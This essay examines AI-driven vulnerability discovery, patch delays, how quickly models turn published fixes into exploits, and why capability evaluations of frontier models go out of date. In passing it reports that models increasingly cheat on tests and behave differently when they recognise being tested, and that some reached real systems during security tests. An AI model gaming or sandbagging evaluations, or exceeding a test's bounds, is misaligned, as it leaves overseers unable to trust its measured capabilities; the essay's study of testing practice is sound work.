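| Date in 2026 | Findings of all severities | Marked as fixed |
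|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger and recorded only 15 more fixes, which VulnCheck calls a staggering failure. But dividing the fixes by all findings makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and in May most of the findings were still waiting for a human check. The ledger probably also omits many fixes, since VulnCheck itself counted 442 entries in the CVE register that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

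KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger covers only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, not flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Companies can patch their own code much faster. Palo Alto Networks says it has patched all 75 of its vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its tools to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. The backlog is mainly a problem for projects that depend on volunteers, but many companies use those projects' code.

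Better filtering reduces the burden on maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The people doing the search check the findings so that maintainers don't have to, although someone still has to write and test the fixes.

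A team's repair speed also limits how often it should run a full search. Suppose a team can fix ten vulnerabilities a month and a retest finds 75. Clearing the list will take seven and a half months, and if jumps arrive twice a year on average, there is a 71% chance of another one in that time. A second full search before then would mostly lengthen the list. It could still be worthwhile if it found something more urgent than the flaws already there, so the team might search only its most exposed code until it catches up.

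### The gap between a fix and its installation

Even when developers fix a flaw promptly, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly models can do this with N-days, which are known vulnerabilities that some users have not yet patched. They gave Anthropic's models published fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the core of Windows.

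Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the Firefox flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 built one. For Windows, Mythos Preview produced eight complete exploits at an average cost of about $2,000 each. No other model produced any.

Users usually wait much longer than that for protection. The median delay between a Firefox fix becoming public and its release to users was 19 days. On Windows, one of the faster update systems takes about seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices and does not force a restart until day 11.

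The experiment covers only exploit development, and an actual attacker would also need to find victims and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows exploits require an attacker who already has limited access to the machine. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, with the safeguards on its public models switched off. Still, exploit development used to be the slowest step for many attackers, and the study suggests that a strong model can finish it before most users are protected.

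Frequent retesting therefore has an awkward side effect, because each flaw it finds leads to a fix, and each published fix gives attackers another opportunity until users install it. Leaving the flaws in place would be worse in the long run, because attackers will get models that can find them too. But the exploit times in this study strengthen the case for getting updates installed faster before paying for extra audits.

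Software makers can also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Mozilla, for example, has moved from roughly monthly to roughly weekly small updates.

### What human auditors still examine

Some of the most serious weaknesses lie in business rules, system design or an organisation's procedures rather than in coding mistakes. For example, a bank's payment system might let the same employee create and approve a large transfer. The program may do exactly what its developers intended, so a tester has to know how the bank ought to work to recognise this kind of flaw, called a business-logic flaw. A design flaw might be a network that gives a supplier far more access than it needs, and an organisational flaw might be a help desk that resets an administrator's password for anyone who phones.

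Published tests of AI tools provide little evidence about such weaknesses. Snyk's benchmark leaves out business-logic flaws. The detection system in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) looks for recurring coding mistakes and excludes one-off design flaws and configuration errors. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because software can reliably confirm whether they are real. No program can similarly confirm that a bank's approval process is unsafe.

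This doesn't prove that models are bad at finding business-logic flaws. Palo Alto Networks says frontier models can find logic flaws that traditional tools miss. Cloudflare gives a model access to internal documents and settings so it can judge whether a bug matters in the company's live systems. As owners supply more of this background, models may do more of the work. But much of what auditors need to know is not written down, so they often have to interview staff to learn how people actually use a system.

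People also have to decide what to do about the findings. Cloudflare found that a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug while breaking another feature unnoticed, so a person reviews every fix. An auditor can judge whether a long list of flaws has a common cause, such as a badly designed component that the company should replace.

Human audits and model searches therefore need different schedules. A stronger model is a good reason to search the code again, but it doesn't change who can approve a bank transfer. The owner should review those permissions when the business changes, and at fixed intervals in case a change went unnoticed. The two kinds of test overlap, since human auditors increasingly use models. An owner who commissions a yearly audit should ask which models the auditors will use, and could arrange for them to repeat only the code search if a much stronger model appears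 before the next audit.

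## Repeating capability tests on the models themselves

Owners who plan to search their code again when a much stronger model appears need to know how strong each model is. Most rely on capability tests by developers and bodies such as AISI. Those tests also go out of date, sometimes even when the model's name hasn't changed.

### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step range The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Earlier models had finished neither. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their best single run completed 22 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps of Cooling Tower.

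| Range | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | solved in 3 of 10 attempts | solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | not solved | solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. After testing the later checkpoint, AISI wrote that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

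Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives about an 18% chance that two equally able checkpoints would produce a lead as large as the one on The Last Ones. The chance is about 11% for Cooling Tower, if AISI gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts there too. The later checkpoint did better on both, so it is probably stronger, but its true advantage could be much smaller or larger than the table shows. A tester would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%.

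### How the token budget changes the result

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens on security tasks as testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger token budgets used to make little difference. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that most models stopped improving long before they reached their token limits.

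Token budget has a large effect on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Time horizons also depend on the budget. The table combines AISI's estimates with one from the firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

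| Model and success rate | Horizon with the smaller budget | Horizon with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Current frontier, 80% (AISI) | about 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | about 14 hours (50 million) |
| One recent model, 80% (AISI) | about 40 minutes (2.5 million) | about 4 hours (50 million) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% (Lyptus) | 3.1 hours (2 million) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |

In the first row, the horizon becomes seven times as long, or 2.8 doublings. At AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, two testers with different budgets could get results for the same model that differ by 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert only 12 hours.

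The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Both are shorter than the 4.7 months that AISI estimated before it had tested Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

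The trend is steeper at large token budgets because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined 71 security puzzles in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden string. Newer models solved more of the puzzles, especially the hard ones, and did so more reliably. A tester who keeps an old, small budget so that scores stay comparable will therefore tend to underestimate the newest models' capabilities the most.

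### Why a failed test does not prove inability

A model may fail a test only because it ran out of tokens. AISI has found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for security.

A low success rate can also look like zero. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. With ten attempts at the smaller budget, a tester has a 60% chance of seeing no successes and reporting that the model can't do the task. At the larger budget, the chance of seeing none is 3%.

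More tokens don't always help, though. On a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no improvement between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. If a model is still improving when the tokens run out, its score is only a lower limit on its ability. If it stopped improving much earlier, extra tokens would probably not have changed the result, at least with the same scaffold. On The Last Ones, the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later checkpoint had levelled off at a high average, but short of all 32 steps.

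A different scaffold might produce a different curve. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, a report on GPT-5.2-Codex, warns that testers may need other scaffolds to measure the model's full capability in long attack scenarios. A test result therefore applies to a specific combination of checkpoint, scaffold and budget, and a change in any of the three can make it outdated.

### Models that learn after release

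Current models don't learn from their users. A developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, so in principle the test remains valid until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model kept learning while people used it. Such learning would change the model itself, unlike a feature that looks up past conversations.

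The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its security tests and then learns from users for six months. Some of those users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, so the assistant unintentionally gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities. It may also refuse less often, because many users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request. The assistant would change through a long series of small steps, with no new version to prompt a retest.

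The article's proposals include keeping detailed logs of what a model learns and retesting it if it drifts beyond a set limit from the version that testers examined. But nobody yet has a mature way to measure that drift. A model that learns from every interaction might also learn from the tests, although testers could avoid this by examining a frozen copy. When the article appeared in January 2026, frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

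### What the rules require

The main rules on retesting come from developers' own policies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recent of the four documents in the table. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

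| Rule | When a new assessment is due | Threshold for cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Every 3 to 6 months for a report on all its released models. Also when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | When a new or updated model could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. This includes small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. | High and Critical |
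| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Before a new frontier model's first release, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance. | One level, defined by expected harm |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Light tests, which may be automated, at trigger points that the developer chooses. An updated report when capabilities change materially, and in most cases every six months for a company's most capable models. | Developers set their own risk levels |

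The EU code is the most explicit about the changes described above. Its examples of a material change include further training, new tools and more computation per task. Anthropic's policy sets the clearest timetable, but the risks it names are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous behaviour by the models, and the automation of research. It sets no threshold for a sudden gain limited to security skills. An earlier version mentioned cyber attacks without setting a threshold, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The company still tests its models' cyber abilities.

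Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply it, the company has to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. OpenAI's thresholds depend only on what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

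Apart from the fixed timetables, these rules are partly circular. The developer must run a new assessment if the model has become much more capable, but it may need a test to find that out. A rule based on capability would have worked for the later Mythos Preview checkpoint only if someone was already testing each checkpoint.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The higher Critical level requires unaided zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

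OpenAI first applied the High rating in February 2026. *GPT-5.3-Codex* says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and applied the rating as a precaution. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had the same rating. The models had improved in those five months, but the rating did not change because each of the system's two levels can cover a good deal of progress.

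On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model that became GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based partly on expert assessments. The company paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

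The company used both automated benchmarks and expert-led tests to reach its final rating. Even without the risk of memorised exploits, the model's perfect score on ExploitBench could not have shown that it met the threshold, because the threshold refers to many critical systems and the benchmark covers only one JavaScript engine. The expert-led tests were closer to the threshold's definition, but they involved only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, so the rating still required judgement.

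This case supports testing during development. If OpenAI had waited for the finished model, it would have learned of the risk later and had less time to strengthen its own security. The case also shows how a quick warning and a slower expert assessment can work together. However, the process had limited independence, since OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided on the rating.

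### The limits of continuous testing

Tests can become too easy faster than people can build new ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which people had eight hours to solve security puzzles using frontier models from August 2025 as chatbots. Even participants with some security background found the harder puzzles very difficult. By the time RAND published its results, people with no such background could solve all of them with newer AI tools. Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build, was unsolved until a new generation of OpenAI's models solved it in every completed run.

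Running an existing test is fairly cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 for one checkpoint, or $178,000 for fifty, which a large developer can easily afford. Ranges cost more, and AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further point costs more than the one before.

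Building a hard, realistic test costs far more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a benchmark made from serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability could cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. Canal would also have to bid against hostile governments. The benchmark would lose its value as the flaws became public, but keeping them secret would leave users of the affected software exposed.

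According to Axios, some outside testers get only days with a new model where they once had weeks, and several often share one connection with a usage limit. These limits rule out some of the most informative tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so a tester with five days, running one attempt at a time, would finish two runs of that length. Developers also grant access voluntarily, which gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. A low score may therefore reflect how a model behaves when observed rather than what it can do.

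Testing can also be dangerous. Martin describes cases from the summer of 2026 in which models reached real systems during security tests.

Automated scores also need expert interpretation. AISI found that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure is little evidence that it was weak at attacking industrial equipment. A higher overall score also doesn't mean that a new model can do everything the old one could. In unpublished work that AISI summarises, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks.

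### Fewer deep tests, or a test of every checkpoint

Anthropic's experience supports testing less often but more thoroughly. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because its teams were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities, and that the delay led to better tests. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A careless test can be worse than no test if people treat a low score as proof of safety.

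However, at the current doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons grow 2.4-fold in the six months between tests. If jumps arrive at random twice a year on average, as in the earlier calculation for software audits, a developer who tests every six months would be relying on a result older than the latest jump 37% of the time. Testing every three months would reduce this to 21%.

The case for testing every checkpoint is that risk begins before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. At that stage, someone could also steal a checkpoint, or staff could misuse it. Frequent tests also show roughly when an ability appeared, which may help a developer find the cause.

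Frequent testing produces false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 50 checkpoints and each test has a 5% chance of signalling a jump that isn't real. The developer should then expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 92%. If every alarm led to weeks of expert work, staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Calling in the experts only when a repeat test also signals a jump would cut false alarms to about one in every eight such series. But it would also miss more real jumps. If a single test detects 80% of them, two tests in a row detect 64%.

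The two approaches work best together, because automated tests can show when a deeper one is needed:

1. The developer runs the same automated tasks on every checkpoint that it plans to use or release. Most can have small budgets, but some should have large ones, since recent gains may be visible only there.
2. If scores rise by more than chance would explain, the developer repeats the test, preferably with tasks the model has not seen.
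3. If the second test confirms the rise, experts examine the model with better scaffolds, larger budgets and realistic targets.
4. Experts also examine the strongest model at least every six months, because the automated tasks may not cover the skill that has improved.

Testing with the large budgets in the first step need not be expensive. Ten full attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $850 at the price AISI paid for Opus 4.6, although newer models may cost more. AISI is trying to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large budget. If that works, testing every checkpoint will be much more informative for the same money.

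Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices already resemble parts of this scheme, and the EU code's light tests are close to the scheme's first step. The public mostly has no record of which checkpoint, scaffold and budget produced each score, and no notice when a model changes without a new name. In the meantime, a company that uses AI to search its own code could run a rough check by keeping a private set of vulnerabilities it has fixed but never published, and testing every month how many its usual model finds in the old code. A sudden rise would suggest that the model or its scaffold had improved, and that the current code was worth searching again.
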